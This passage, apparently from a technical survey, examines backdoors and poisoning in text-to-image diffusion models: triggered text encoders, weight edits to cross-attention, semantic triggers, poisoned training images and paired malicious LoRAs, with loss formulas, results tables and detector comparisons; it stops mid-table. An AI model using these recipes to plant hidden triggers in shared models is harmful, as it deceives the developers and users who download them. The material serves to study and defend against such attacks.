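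Removing so many directions also affects harmless prompts. A simple classifier trained on the same vectors recognised 94.5 percent of unsafe terms but also flagged some harmless ones. It flagged 27.0 percent of harmless terms on neighbouring subjects, such as medical emergencies and combat sports, and 3.4 percent of other harmless terms. The more directions Park and colleagues removed, the more the vectors for these neighbouring subjects changed. They measured this damage in the embeddings, which only imperfectly predict the effect on the images.

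Their own method, CALM, uses pairs of matching unsafe and harmless phrases. It first checks whether the prompt is closer to the unsafe member of each pair:

mᵢ = cos(x, uᵢ) − cos(x, bᵢ)

where x is the prompt's vector and uᵢ and bᵢ are the vectors of the unsafe and harmless phrases. CALM combines these margins into a score for each category and selects at most three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it changes nothing. Otherwise it moves only the offending tokens, and only as far as the harmless side of a boundary. During the first 30 percent of the denoising steps, it also subtracts the unsafe part of the guidance.

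The next table gives the percentage of successful attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for three collections of adversarial prompts, and the FID on ordinary captions.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 24.53 |
| ESD | 45.6 | 33.6 | 62.7 | 27.78 |
| UCE | 11.4 | 26.5 | 41.4 | 25.29 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 28.4 | 60.3 | 26.44 |
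| CALM | 7.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 24.68 |

CALM had the lowest rate on each collection in this table and barely changed the FID. The comparison leaves out AdvUnlearn, and the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable: 73 percent of attacks on ESD succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' test and 34 percent did here, under an attack of the same name. Park and colleagues may have used a fixed set of prompts rather than computing new ones for each defence. They acknowledge that white-box attacks designed around CALM remain a challenge.

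On newer models, CALM lowered the Ring-A-Bell rate from 69.6 to 24.1 percent for SDXL and from 62.0 to 19.0 percent for OmniGen2. FLUX.1's rate fell only from 73.4 to 43.0 percent, and its CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.286. Because CALM runs alongside the model, a user with the weights can also run the model without it.

### A backdoor planted before removal

Concept removal usually starts from a model that somebody else has published. In *Erased but Not Forgotten* (not to be confused with Jiang and colleagues' paper), Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who links a trigger to a concept that others are likely to remove, then uploads the altered model. Even after a developer downloads it, removes the concept and checks that prompts naming the concept no longer work, the trigger may still produce it.

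They planted the link through doctored training pairs, in the text encoder, in the cross-attention layers, or throughout the U-Net. They then applied six removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one experiment the concepts were ten kinds of object, such as birds and ships. The table shows how often the trigger produced the supposedly removed object, as judged by a ten-class classifier, so about 10 percent is chance level and means the backdoor no longer works.

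| Removal method and what it edits | Doctored data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (cross-attention) | 83.8 | 9.8 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| RECE (cross-attention, with adversarial search) | 92.7 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 94.4 |
| ESD (U-Net) | 47.7 | 8.5 | 38.0 | 70.8 |
| MACE (U-Net) | 64.5 | 13.0 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| RECELER (U-Net, with adversarial search) | 39.1 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 34.9 |
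| AdvUnlearn (text encoder) | 28.4 | 82.8 | 44.1 | 61.6 |

In the text-encoder column, the backdoor makes the encoder turn the trigger into nearly the same vectors as the forbidden word. The five methods that edit the U-Net disable this backdoor because the edited U-Net rejects those vectors whichever word produced them. AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged and relies on the encoder not to produce the forbidden vectors. Its adversarial search evidently didn't find the trigger, and the backdoor worked 82.8 percent of the time.

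No method fully removed the backdoor that was spread through the whole U-Net. RECELER resisted it best, but in a similar test with celebrities, it lowered the recognition rate from 91.6 to 67.4 percent for people the model was supposed to keep, even without a backdoor.

For sexual content, Braun and colleagues counted exposed body parts in images from 931 prompts. The backdoor in the whole U-Net raised the count from 52 to 819 after erasure with RECE and from 197 to 820 after ESD. After AdvUnlearn, the count more than doubled, from 18 to 38, but was still lower than for any other method under this attack, so AdvUnlearn's weakness with objects doesn't fully carry over to nudity.

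The problem also affects transformers. On FLUX.1-dev, the same kind of backdoor raised the count from 275 to 761 after ESD and from 245 to 702 after UCE, while a backdoor in the text encoder had almost no effect.

An ordinary quality check probably wouldn't reveal the tampering. Before concept removal, the model with the backdoor throughout its U-Net recognisably drew 91.8 percent of the celebrities it was supposed to keep, almost the same as the clean model. Monitoring the model's internal activations separated prompts with the trigger from clean ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A developer who starts from a trusted copy of the weights avoids attacks that alter the model file, but not those that enter through the original training data.

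## Backdoored text encoders in a model that has three

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a text encoder without using any images or touching the denoiser. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) showed this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one example, the prompt asks for a boat on a lake, but one "o" is Cyrillic instead of Latin. The two letters look the same but have different codes, so the encoder receives different tokens. When the altered encoder receives the Cyrillic letter, it outputs the vectors for a photo of the singer Rick Astley, and the pipeline draws him instead of the boat.

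The attacker needs only the public CLIP encoder and a collection of English captions to create the backdoor. They then publish the altered encoder, for example at a web address that resembles the original's. Most pipelines use a downloaded text encoder without training it further, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive retraining.

### The backdoor loss and the utility loss

Training starts with two identical copies of the encoder. One copy, E, stays frozen, and the program changes only the other, Ẽ. The backdoor loss is

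L_backdoor = average over prompts v of d( E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t) )

where v ⊕ t is an ordinary prompt with the trigger t inserted, y is the attacker's target prompt and d is the negative cosine similarity. Lowering this loss teaches the altered copy to give every triggered prompt the vectors that the original gives to the target. The denoiser then draws the target as if the user had asked for it.

The utility loss is

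L_utility = average over prompts w of d( E(w), Ẽ(w) )

Training minimises L_utility + β · L_backdoor, with β = 0.1 in the main tests. The L_utility term keeps the altered copy's output the same as the original's for prompts without the trigger. The typo training described earlier has a similar structure, but it teaches the encoder to give the same output despite a changed character, whereas this attack uses a changed character to trigger the attacker's chosen output.

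Struppek and colleagues tested what happens when either loss is missing or has too much weight. The first column of figures compares images from triggered prompts with the target prompt. For the original encoder, this column shows the score when a user types the target prompt.

| Training | CLIP score against the target | Embedding similarity on clean prompts | FID on clean prompts | ImageNet accuracy |
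|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 30.3 | 1.00 | 17.1 | 69.8% |
| Utility loss only (β = 0) | 15.7 | 0.99 | 17.7 | 69.1% |
| Both, β = 0.1 | 30.8 | 0.98 | 17.5 | 69.2% |
| Both, β = 1 | 31.5 | 0.98 | 16.9 | 69.0% |
| Both, β = 10 | 32.1 | 0.40 | 140.9 | 8.8% |
| Backdoor loss only | 29.1 | 0.27 | 155.5 | 2.2% |

Without the backdoor loss, images generated with the trigger matched the target no better than unrelated pictures would. The backdoor still worked without the utility loss, but the encoder was useless for everything else. Results were stable for any weight β between 0.05 and 1, so an attacker doesn't need to tune it carefully.

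Struppek and colleagues planted one backdoor in about 100 seconds on a single graphics card. They also planted 32 in the same encoder, each with its own trigger, and the backdoors still worked. When they put that encoder into an image search tool, the triggers made the tool return pictures of the targets, so the tampering can affect more than image generation.

A second version of the attack changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. For each training prompt, the target is the same prompt with the word containing the trigger replaced by a phrase such as "black and white photo". This version sometimes failed to alter celebrities' appearance. The version that replaces the whole image sometimes left traces of the original scene, especially when the trigger was in an extra keyword such as the name of an art website.

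Scanning prompts for non-Latin letters could catch the Cyrillic "o" but would probably miss other triggers, because the same training works with emojis, acronyms and ordinary words.

### Seven combinations of three encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only one text encoder, so an attacker who controls it controls everything the denoiser receives from the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 has three (CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL), so if an attacker tampers with one, the other two still supply correct vectors. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues tested how much protection this gives.

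They trained a backdoored version of each encoder separately, using the same two losses with β = 0.9. They then ran Stable Diffusion 3 with all seven combinations in which at least one encoder was backdoored. The trigger was again a Cyrillic "o", placed in any suitable word for the first two goals below, in "dog" for the third and in "pointing" for the fourth.

| Attacker's goal | Example | Smallest set as effective as all three | Success rate |
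|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole image | Any prompt gives a white teapot | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5 | About 98% |
| Change the style | The scene becomes a pencil sketch | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | About 100% |
| Swap an object | A dog becomes a banana | CLIP-G | 100% |
| Change an action | Pointing at an animal becomes holding it | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% |

With both CLIP encoders backdoored and T5 clean, the attack replaced the whole image 70 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing the whole image requires all three encoders, but that is true only if the attacker wants the highest success rate. T5 holds about 85 percent of the three encoders' 5.6 billion weights, so an attacker might well accept the lower rate to avoid training it.

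### Training a fraction of the weights

To reduce the cost, Chen and colleagues developed MELT, which trains a LoRA for each chosen encoder instead of the encoder itself. A LoRA's change to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, so the program trains only 16,000 numbers. MELT adds matrices like A and B to the attention and feed-forward layers. For each goal, the table compares full training of the smallest effective set of encoders with MELT on the same set. The untouched model had an FID of 24.46.

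| Goal | Weights trained, full / MELT | Success, full / MELT | FID on clean prompts, full / MELT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 5,584 million / 11.4 million | 97.8% / 99% | 25.99 / 25.01 |
| Style | 818 million / 8.1 million | 99.6% / 100% | 24.35 / 24.29 |
| Object | 695 million / 6.3 million | 100% / 99% | 24.82 / 24.78 |
| Action | 818 million / 8.1 million | 76% / 77% | 24.54 / 24.54 |

MELT trained between 0.11 and 0.2 percent of the three encoders' combined weights. For the last three goals, it trained about 1 percent of the weights in the encoders it altered, which is a fairer comparison. Computing time falls by less than the number of trained weights does, because each training step still runs the whole encoder. But training fewer weights takes much less memory, which matters most for T5.

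### How noticeable is the tampering?

The backdoors hardly changed image quality on clean prompts, as measured by FID. Across the seven combinations and four goals, fully trained backdoors scored from 24.34 to 26.04, with the highest scores coming from attacks that replaced the whole image. A user comparing a few pictures would be unlikely to see the difference.

The CLIP scores on clean prompts also stayed close to the original model's 15.03, ranging from 14.44 to 15.83. But images that match their prompts usually score about 30, and Struppek and colleagues measured 15.7 between images and unrelated prompts. If the evaluation paired images with the wrong captions, the score would stay near 15 whatever the backdoor did. The evidence that Stable Diffusion 3 still follows clean prompts is therefore weaker than it looks, and FID can't show whether it does.

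Chen and colleagues tested the whole-image and style attacks on 50 captions, so a difference of one or two percentage points in success rate between methods means little. They scored every case automatically. For objects and styles, they used a CLIP classifier trained for each target. For whole images and actions, they used BLIP, a vision-language model, to answer a yes-or-no question about the picture. Most of the evidence comes from a single model, though the study includes checks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with one target for each of three goals.

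Different researchers' tests of the same attack can give very different success rates. EvilEdit, an attack on the denoiser, succeeded 100 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Chen and colleagues' comparison. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it never succeeded on that model when the goal was to turn a dog into a cat.

### Editing one matrix

TWIST also plants a backdoor in a text encoder, but it needs no captions for training. It changes a single matrix in the middle of the encoder:

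W′ = W + u vᵀ, so that W′h = Wh + (v · h) u

Here h is the input to the matrix. The attacker chooses v so that v · h is large when the prompt contains the trigger, and u so that adding it turns the trigger's meaning into the target's. If v · h is 1 for "dog" and 0.01 for "table", the output shifts by u for "dog" but by only a hundredth of u for "table", which has almost no effect.

To find the edit, the program minimises

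L = average over phrases c of ‖ Ẽ(c(s)) − E(y) ‖² + λ · (size of the edit)²

where c(s) is the trigger word s in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and y is the target. Averaging over phrases makes the backdoor work in different contexts, and the second term limits the effect on other prompts. The edit worked best in the seventh layer of CLIP's encoder and much less well near the beginning or end. It changes 2.36 million weights, but u and v together contain only 3,840 numbers.

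On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the edit took 25 seconds and succeeded 91 percent of the time, averaged over four object swaps. Li and colleagues claim a 78 percent improvement over EvilEdit, which they treat as the best earlier method. Rickrolling reached 90 percent in the same test, so TWIST's main advantages over it are that it is faster and needs no training data.

The backdoor usually survived when a user added a LoRA for another purpose. The attack's success rate averaged 88 percent across five LoRAs unrelated to the trigger and 64 percent across five for drawing dogs, one of which disabled the backdoor completely. Customisation may remove tampering by chance, but users can't rely on it.

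Users would soon notice a model that draws a cat whenever they type "dog", but Li and colleagues give more plausible uses for a backdoor, such as making every request for a cola show one company's product. They also report that the most popular text encoder on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share models, had 114,700 downloads, so an altered encoder could reach many people.

They then edited only the T5 encoder of FLUX.1 and left CLIP clean, and the dog still became a cat in 95 percent of images. The edit reduced image quality more than the same swap did on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising FID by 3.27 (from 29.48 to 32.75) compared with 0.64.

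### When clean encoders outweigh a tampered one

In a diffusion pipeline with several text encoders, the denoiser has learned to combine their vectors, and it will combine them even when they contradict each other. Unlike an aircraft's redundant computers, the pipeline doesn't compare the encoders' results and disregard one that disagrees. This is why backdooring one of Stable Diffusion 3's three encoders could be enough when the goal was to swap an object, even though the other two were clean.

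The outcome probably depends in part on how much of the prompt the attacker wants to override. Suppose the prompt is "a dog on the sofa" and the target replaces the dog with a cup. The vectors from all three encoders still describe the sofa and conflict only over whether a dog or a cup is on it. If the target is only a white teapot, the clean vectors conflict with it over the entire scene. In that case, a clean T5 prevented the attack in about 30 percent of images.

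Varying the prompt length would test this explanation. If it is right, attacks that replace the whole image through the two CLIP encoders should succeed less often as prompts get longer, because a more detailed prompt gives a clean encoder more content to pass on.

This explanation doesn't fit style changes well. A clean encoder's vectors for an ordinary prompt contain little that conflicts with a pencil sketch, so one backdoored encoder should be enough, but matching the full attack required backdooring both CLIP encoders. Perhaps one backdoored encoder produces only a faint version of the style, which the classifier doesn't always detect.

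The result for actions has a different cause. Backdooring T5 as well as the two CLIP encoders did not raise the success rate above 76 percent, so T5's clean vectors were not limiting the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that the denoiser's handling of space and contact limits it. A useful control would be to prompt the unmodified model directly for a boy holding a dog and record how often BLIP detects that action in the images. If that rate were also about 76 percent, the backdoor would be working as well as it could.

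The role of each encoder also matters. Li and colleagues describe FLUX.1's CLIP encoder as supplying a summary of the whole prompt, while T5 supplies detailed vectors for the sequence of words. This difference may explain why a backdoor in T5 was enough to swap an object in FLUX.1, and why HiRM, a concept removal method that edited only CLIP, had limited success on that model. In Stable Diffusion 3, a backdoor in CLIP-G alone was enough for the same kind of swap. A clean encoder is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline is safe unless one also knows what the denoiser takes from that encoder.

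Extra encoders can make some attacks easier, because the attacker can choose which one to imitate. A user who installs an altered CLIP-G is vulnerable to object swaps even if the other two encoders come from a trusted source. If the user downloads the whole pipeline from a stranger, redundancy offers no protection, since the stranger can alter every encoder.

### Semantic drift on prompts without a trigger

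The utility loss limits the average change in the encoder's output, but the output for a few kinds of prompt can still change a great deal. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied a Rickrolling backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that was meant to make pictures black and white whenever the trigger appeared. When they asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the altered model produced a colour picture, so the backdoor had damaged the model's ability to produce the style it was meant to add.

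They call this effect semantic drift and measure it for a prompt x by comparing the original encoder with the altered one:

drift(x) = 1 − cos( E(x), Ẽ(x) )

For each style, they combined 20 subjects with six phrases describing the style, such as "grayscale photo" or "monochrome photo". They compared these 120 prompts with 120 others that used neutral phrases such as "studio photo". None of the prompts contained the trigger. For the black-and-white backdoor, the average drift was 9.43 times as large on prompts about the style as on neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that blurred the picture and 1.50 for one that inserted a dog.

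The images showed the same pattern for the black-and-white backdoor. CLIP scores fell significantly more on prompts about the style than on neutral prompts, and some fell by about a third. For the dog backdoor, the two groups of prompts did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still show hidden damage, but the evidence for this is weak. At the fifth percentile, the score fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones. At the first percentile, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

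Earlier tests missed the drift because they averaged over general captions. If one caption in 200 asked for a black-and-white picture and its score fell by 0.10, the average would fall by only 0.0005.

Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to a conflict between the two losses. Let Δ(x) be the difference between the altered and original vectors for x. For a prompt that differs from the target x₀ by a small amount δ,

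Δ(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(x₀) + J · δ

where J describes how quickly the difference changes from one prompt to the next. The utility loss holds the target itself almost still, so Δ(x₀) is small. Meanwhile, the backdoor loss pulls many triggered prompts towards the target, and the space around it has to stretch to make room for them. J becomes large, so small changes of wording near the target produce large shifts. Their measurements fit this account. Near the black-and-white style, the drift varied more between similar prompts than it did elsewhere, and more of that variation lay along two directions. The fit doesn't prove that the conflict between losses is the cause.

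### Could drift reveal a backdoor?

Calculating the drift requires a clean copy of the encoder. Someone who has one can check whether the suspect file is identical to it, or use the clean copy instead. Drift would be more useful for inspecting an encoder that its publisher claims to have improved, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's. An inspector could measure drift for thousands of styles, objects and names, and look for a group of related prompts that drifted much more than the rest.

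A large drift around one subject would show that the encoder had changed there, but not why. AdvUnlearn also changes a text encoder's output for one subject on purpose, and Struppek and colleagues used their own attack to make an encoder ignore words associated with nudity. A drift test could easily flag such a safety measure as a backdoor.

Some backdoors may also cause too little drift to stand out. The dog backdoor's ratio of 1.50 would be hard to spot in a search through thousands of subjects. Chen and Zhu also tested a backdoor made by training only the input vector of one new token. It barely affected the CLIP scores of prompts about the target style. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (2025) uses a related edit to reduce bias, changing 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4,864 in FLUX while leaving the input vectors of unrelated words untouched. An attacker who edited an encoder this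 way would cause almost no drift on prompts that didn't contain the edited word.

An inspector without a clean encoder could still prompt the model for pictures in a range of common styles and check whether the pictures have them. This test would have exposed the black-and-white backdoor, since the model could no longer reliably produce black-and-white photographs on request. It takes much more computing than comparing embeddings, because the model has to generate every picture. In Stable Diffusion 3, the test might also miss the backdoor if the clean encoders supplied enough of the style to hide the damage, so an inspector would do better to check each encoder's embeddings separately.

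## Backdoors in the denoiser, poisoned training data and malicious adapters

Replacing a suspect text encoder with a clean copy removes any backdoor in it, but doesn't help if the attacker altered the denoiser, poisoned its training data or published an adapter that changes its behavior. Some of these attacks need no trigger in the prompt, so a detector that looks for suspicious words will miss them.

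### A trigger in the starting noise

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, an attack on the denoising process. The attacker trains or fine-tunes a model and publishes it. A user downloads it, measures the quality of its pictures with a score such as FID, and accepts it if the score is as good as advertised. The model works normally when it starts from ordinary noise, but produces one fixed picture if the noise contains the trigger. In one example, with a model trained on faces, the trigger is a pair of glasses and the result is a cat.

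To plant this behaviour, the attacker changes the noising formula for a share of the training examples:

x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n

Here y is the target picture, r is an ordinary picture with the trigger pasted on, and n is the usual noise. When √ᾱₜ is close to 1, the mixture is almost entirely the target. When √ᾱₜ is 0.5, it is equal parts target and trigger picture, plus noise. At the last noising step, only the trigger picture and noise remain. The network learns to predict the noise plus a multiple of r, so during generation it gradually removes the trigger picture and uncovers the target.

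The attacker needs control of the training code as well as the data, because the attack also changes the loss. But Chou and colleagues found that altering 5 percent of the data was enough, and that a few epochs of fine-tuning could plant the backdoor in a clean pretrained model.

Triggering the backdoor is harder because a text-to-image service normally draws the starting noise itself, so an outsider can't add the glasses trigger to it. The trigger could instead enter through a picture the model is asked to repair, or through software that accepts ready-made latents, as FLUX.2's does. But BadDiffusion targets models that work directly on pixels, and in a latent model the trigger would first have to survive the image encoder.

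The same researchers' VillanDiffusion (2023) extended the approach into a general framework that includes text-to-image models, where a word or phrase in the prompt can serve as the trigger. A text trigger makes the backdoor much easier to activate, but it also gives defenders something to look for in the prompt.

### Editing the cross-attention weights

EvilEdit (2024) plants a backdoor without retraining the denoiser. It edits the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn text vectors into keys and values. A simplified version of such an edit shows why it can be so fast. Let W be one of these matrices, c the vector of the trigger and d the vector of the target. The smallest change that makes the trigger produce the target's output is

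W′ = W + (Wd − Wc) cᵀ / ‖c‖²

Multiplying W′ by c gives exactly Wd. The edit takes one calculation per matrix and needs no images or training loop. The title of the EvilEdit paper gives the time for a backdoor as one second. As with TWIST's similar edit to a text encoder, the output for unrelated prompts barely changes.

An attacker using EvilEdit needs the denoiser's weights and has to persuade people to download the edited model. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) count 19.2 million edited weights, about 2 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser. They say EvilEdit avoids the need for large datasets but is inflexible and hard to adapt to other models.

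Its measured success rates support that criticism. It succeeded 98.3 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in their test and 73.2 percent of the time on SDXL in a test reported in *LoRango* (2026). The TWIST study found that it never worked for one object swap. *REDEditing* (2025) added a constraint to this kind of edit to protect the model's unrelated knowledge.

### A backdoor triggered by meaning

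A defender can search for a trigger word by trying many candidates. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes that option by making a whole scene the trigger. The attack, SemBD, responds to a combination of subject, action, object and place, however the user words it. In one example, any description of a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard produces an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

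SemBD edits the same key and value matrices as EvilEdit and leaves the text encoder alone. It starts with 11 paraphrases of the scene, with vectors cᵢ, and collects fragments of those sentences, with vectors fⱼ. For each matrix, training minimises

Σᵢ ‖ W′cᵢ − Wd ‖² + λ · Σⱼ ‖ W′fⱼ − Wfⱼ ‖²

The first sum links every paraphrase to the target. The second keeps the model's response to incomplete descriptions unchanged. Training takes 800 steps. Paraphrases outside the training set also produce the target because CLIP gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, and a matrix maps similar vectors to similar outputs.

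On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SemBD succeeded on all 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5. Its average success rate across five scene-target pairs was 99.9 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6 percent on SDXL. This form of SemBD depends on separate cross-attention layers, which Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 lack.

The backdoor is less precise than its headline figures suggest. Chen and colleagues report that incomplete descriptions set it off 3.0 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7 percent on SDXL, compared with 78 and 81 percent without the second sum. But they built those test prompts from the sentence fragments that the second sum draws on. Newly written prompts with one element missing did worse:

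| Prompt | False activation, SD 1.5 | False activation, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar scene, such as a dog chasing a butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An SDXL user who asked for a butterfly fluttering through a garden could therefore trigger the backdoor by accident. Frequent accidents would help people discover it but would also spread the attacker's picture more widely.

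Wei and colleagues divide backdoor removal into general treatments, such as fine-tuning, and methods that recover the trigger and then train the model to ignore it. Fine-tuning on clean images left SemBD's success rate above 90 percent. Pruning disabled the backdoor only when it deleted 50 percent of the weights, which doubled the FID from 23.8 to 47.5. Recovering the trigger would also be difficult, because SemBD doesn't rely on a single string.

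### Doctored pictures in the training data

An attacker who can't publish a model may still be able to publish pictures that a developer will collect for training. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) describes two such attacks in its survey of earlier work. Nightshade (2024) adds imperceptible perturbations to correctly captioned pictures, so a person who compares a picture with its caption will find nothing wrong. A model whose training data includes a small number of these pictures then draws the wrong thing for the affected prompts. The Silent Branding attack (2025) puts a logo into training pictures, and the model then adds the logo to images whose prompts never mention it.

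Nightshade and Silent Branding both work without a trigger from the user. Nightshade affects people who ask for the poisoned concept, while Silent Branding can also affect people who ask for something unrelated.

Lapid and Dubin poisoned a ControlNet, an add-on network that lets a user set the layout of an image with an edge map, a depth map or a pose. The base model stays frozen, and the ControlNet adds its output to the denoiser's features at each step. To make a poisoned example, the attacker pastes a small logo into the corner of a picture, recomputes the edge map so that it includes the logo's outline, and pairs the map with one fixed sexual image. Training uses the ordinary loss, so the attacker doesn't need access to the training code.

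Each training set had 1,000 pictures, and each test had 100. An output counted as a success only if a classifier labeled it sexual and it resembled the attacker's image.

| Training pictures | Base model | 1% doctored | 5% doctored | 10% doctored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SD 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | SD 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | SD 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ faces | SD 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

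Ten poisoned images were often enough for the attack to succeed, but Lapid and Dubin's claim of more than 90 percent success at 1 percent poisoning doesn't hold for faces on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Success rates also don't rise steadily with the amount of poisoned data, which suggests that chance differences between training runs strongly affect the results.

The user can weaken this backdoor by lowering the ControlNet's weight. At weights below 0.4, the classifier's scores for sexual content were close to zero. The scores rose sharply at weights above 0.5, and for three of the four combinations of model and pictures they levelled off by 0.7. Image prompt adapters showed the same pattern.

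Lapid and Dubin tested no defences. They claim that the poisoned ControlNet is indistinguishable from a clean one on ordinary inputs, but they measured quality only for ControlNets trained on data that was 1, 5 or 10 percent poisoned. Without results for one trained on clean data, it is hard to tell how much the poisoning reduced quality.

### Do small experiments predict web-scale training?

The ControlNet result leaves open how many doctored pictures an attacker would need in a training set of a billion. Ten might be enough if the absolute number matters, but the attacker would need 10 million if the share matters and has to be 1 percent.

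*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attacker needs roughly the same number of doctored samples to poison a language model, whatever the size of the training set. If so, collecting more clean data would give little protection.

That finding may not carry over to image generators. Lapid and Dubin trained for up to 100 passes over the data, including the doctored pictures, while a web-scale run repeats its pictures far less often. Machine-written captions, like those in Stable Diffusion 3's training data, could break an attack that depends on a particular phrase, but a captioning model might well describe a Nightshade picture correctly, which would leave that attack intact. A direct test would hold the number of doctored pictures fixed while increasing the clean data from thousands to many millions.

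Fine-tuning is the more immediate risk. Hobbyists often train adapters on small collections, where even a few doctored pictures make up a large share.

### One malicious LoRA

LoRA files are small, and popular ones have hundreds of thousands of downloads, but hiding a backdoor in one is difficult. Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary LoRA on a mixture of clean and doctored pictures so that "car" would produce a car and "cool car" would produce a cat, a dog or a plane. The backdoor worked only 5.4 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the two phrases have similar vectors and a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn very different pictures for them.

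Their method, MasqLoRA, adds a loss that moves the trigger's vector a directly. With g for the vector of the target and b for that of the harmless word,

L = (1 − cos(a, g))² + (1 + cos(a, b))²

If the trigger starts with a similarity of 0.3 to "cat" and 0.9 to "car", the loss is 0.49 + 3.61 = 4.10. If training changes the similarities to 0.95 and 0.3, the loss falls to about 1.69. The denoiser then receives a vector close to the ordinary one for a cat, so it has little new to learn. MasqLoRA also gives doctored pictures up to six times the normal weight at the noisiest steps, where the outline of an image forms.

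MasqLoRA succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6 percent on SDXL. Lyu and colleagues suggest advertising and political propaganda as possible uses.

People often load several LoRAs at once, such as one for a character and another for a style. When Lyu and colleagues combined four malicious LoRAs, object backdoors still worked 91.6 percent of the time, while the success rate of style backdoors fell from 81.4 to 65.5 percent. The score for harmless prompts also fell, from 31.2 to 27.3 for objects and from 30.6 to 23.4 for styles. Every LoRA in this test was malicious, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user combines one bad LoRA with several good ones.

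### Two LoRAs that are harmless alone

*LoRango*, from September 2026, splits a backdoor between two LoRA files. Each file has a useful function and seems to work normally. Loading both triggers the backdoor, and the model produces the attacker's change, such as a different subject, style or material, without a trigger in the prompt.

One file, the Signature, adds a faint pattern to the denoiser's internal activations. The other, the Payload, has two branches that normally cancel each other. One branch responds to the pattern and the other doesn't. The Payload's effect at a given layer is approximately

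R = u · [ φ(b + δ) − φ(b) ]

where u is the attacker's change, b is a baseline value, δ measures how well the Signature's pattern matches what the Payload is looking for, and φ is GELU, a curved function already present in the denoiser. Without the Signature, δ is 0 and the branches cancel. If b is 1 and a matching Signature makes δ equal to 1, the bracket is about 1.11. A mismatched file that gives a δ of 0.01 produces only 0.01.

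Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 3,000 images for each condition. On SDXL, the attack worked in 2.8 percent of images with the Signature alone, 3.4 percent with the Payload alone and 98.7 percent with both. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were 3.8, 4.6 and 97.9 percent. The pair also worked 95 to 100 percent of the time on RealVisXL, a community version of SDXL, without retraining.

Loading other LoRAs alongside the pair did little to stop it. These are the success rates over 100 images:

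| Attacker's change | No other LoRAs | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Style | 98% | 94% | 91% | 87% |
| Material | 99% | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| Scene structure | 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Evidence for newer models is limited. The attack worked in 19 of 20 images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 16 of 20 on FLUX.1-schnell. MasqLoRA worked in only 4 and 5 of 20, respectively, although it had reached 90 percent on SDXL.

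The attacker's main practical obstacle is getting one person to load both files. The attacker could advertise them as companions, but *LoRango* doesn't measure how often users would combine them. Inspecting every combination would be a lot of work for a repository, because a thousand LoRAs form 499,500 pairs.

### What backdoor detectors look for

T2IShield (2024) looks for signs of a backdoor in the cross-attention maps, which show where in the image each word has most influence. In a normal prompt, "cat" and "sofa" have different maps. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the maps of different words take on a similar structure when a trigger is active, an effect called assimilation. One version of T2IShield judges each prompt separately, and another uses the statistical distribution of the maps.

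NaviT2I (2025) measures how much each word changes the activity of the model's neurons in the first denoising steps, and flags a prompt if one word has an unusually large effect. UFID (2025) alters the prompt slightly and generates several images. If the images are suspiciously alike, a backdoor may be forcing the same result.

Chen and colleagues ran these detectors against seven attacks. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged. The top row is for a model without a backdoor, so every flag there is a false alarm.

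| Attack | T2IShield, single prompt | T2IShield, distribution | NaviT2I | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
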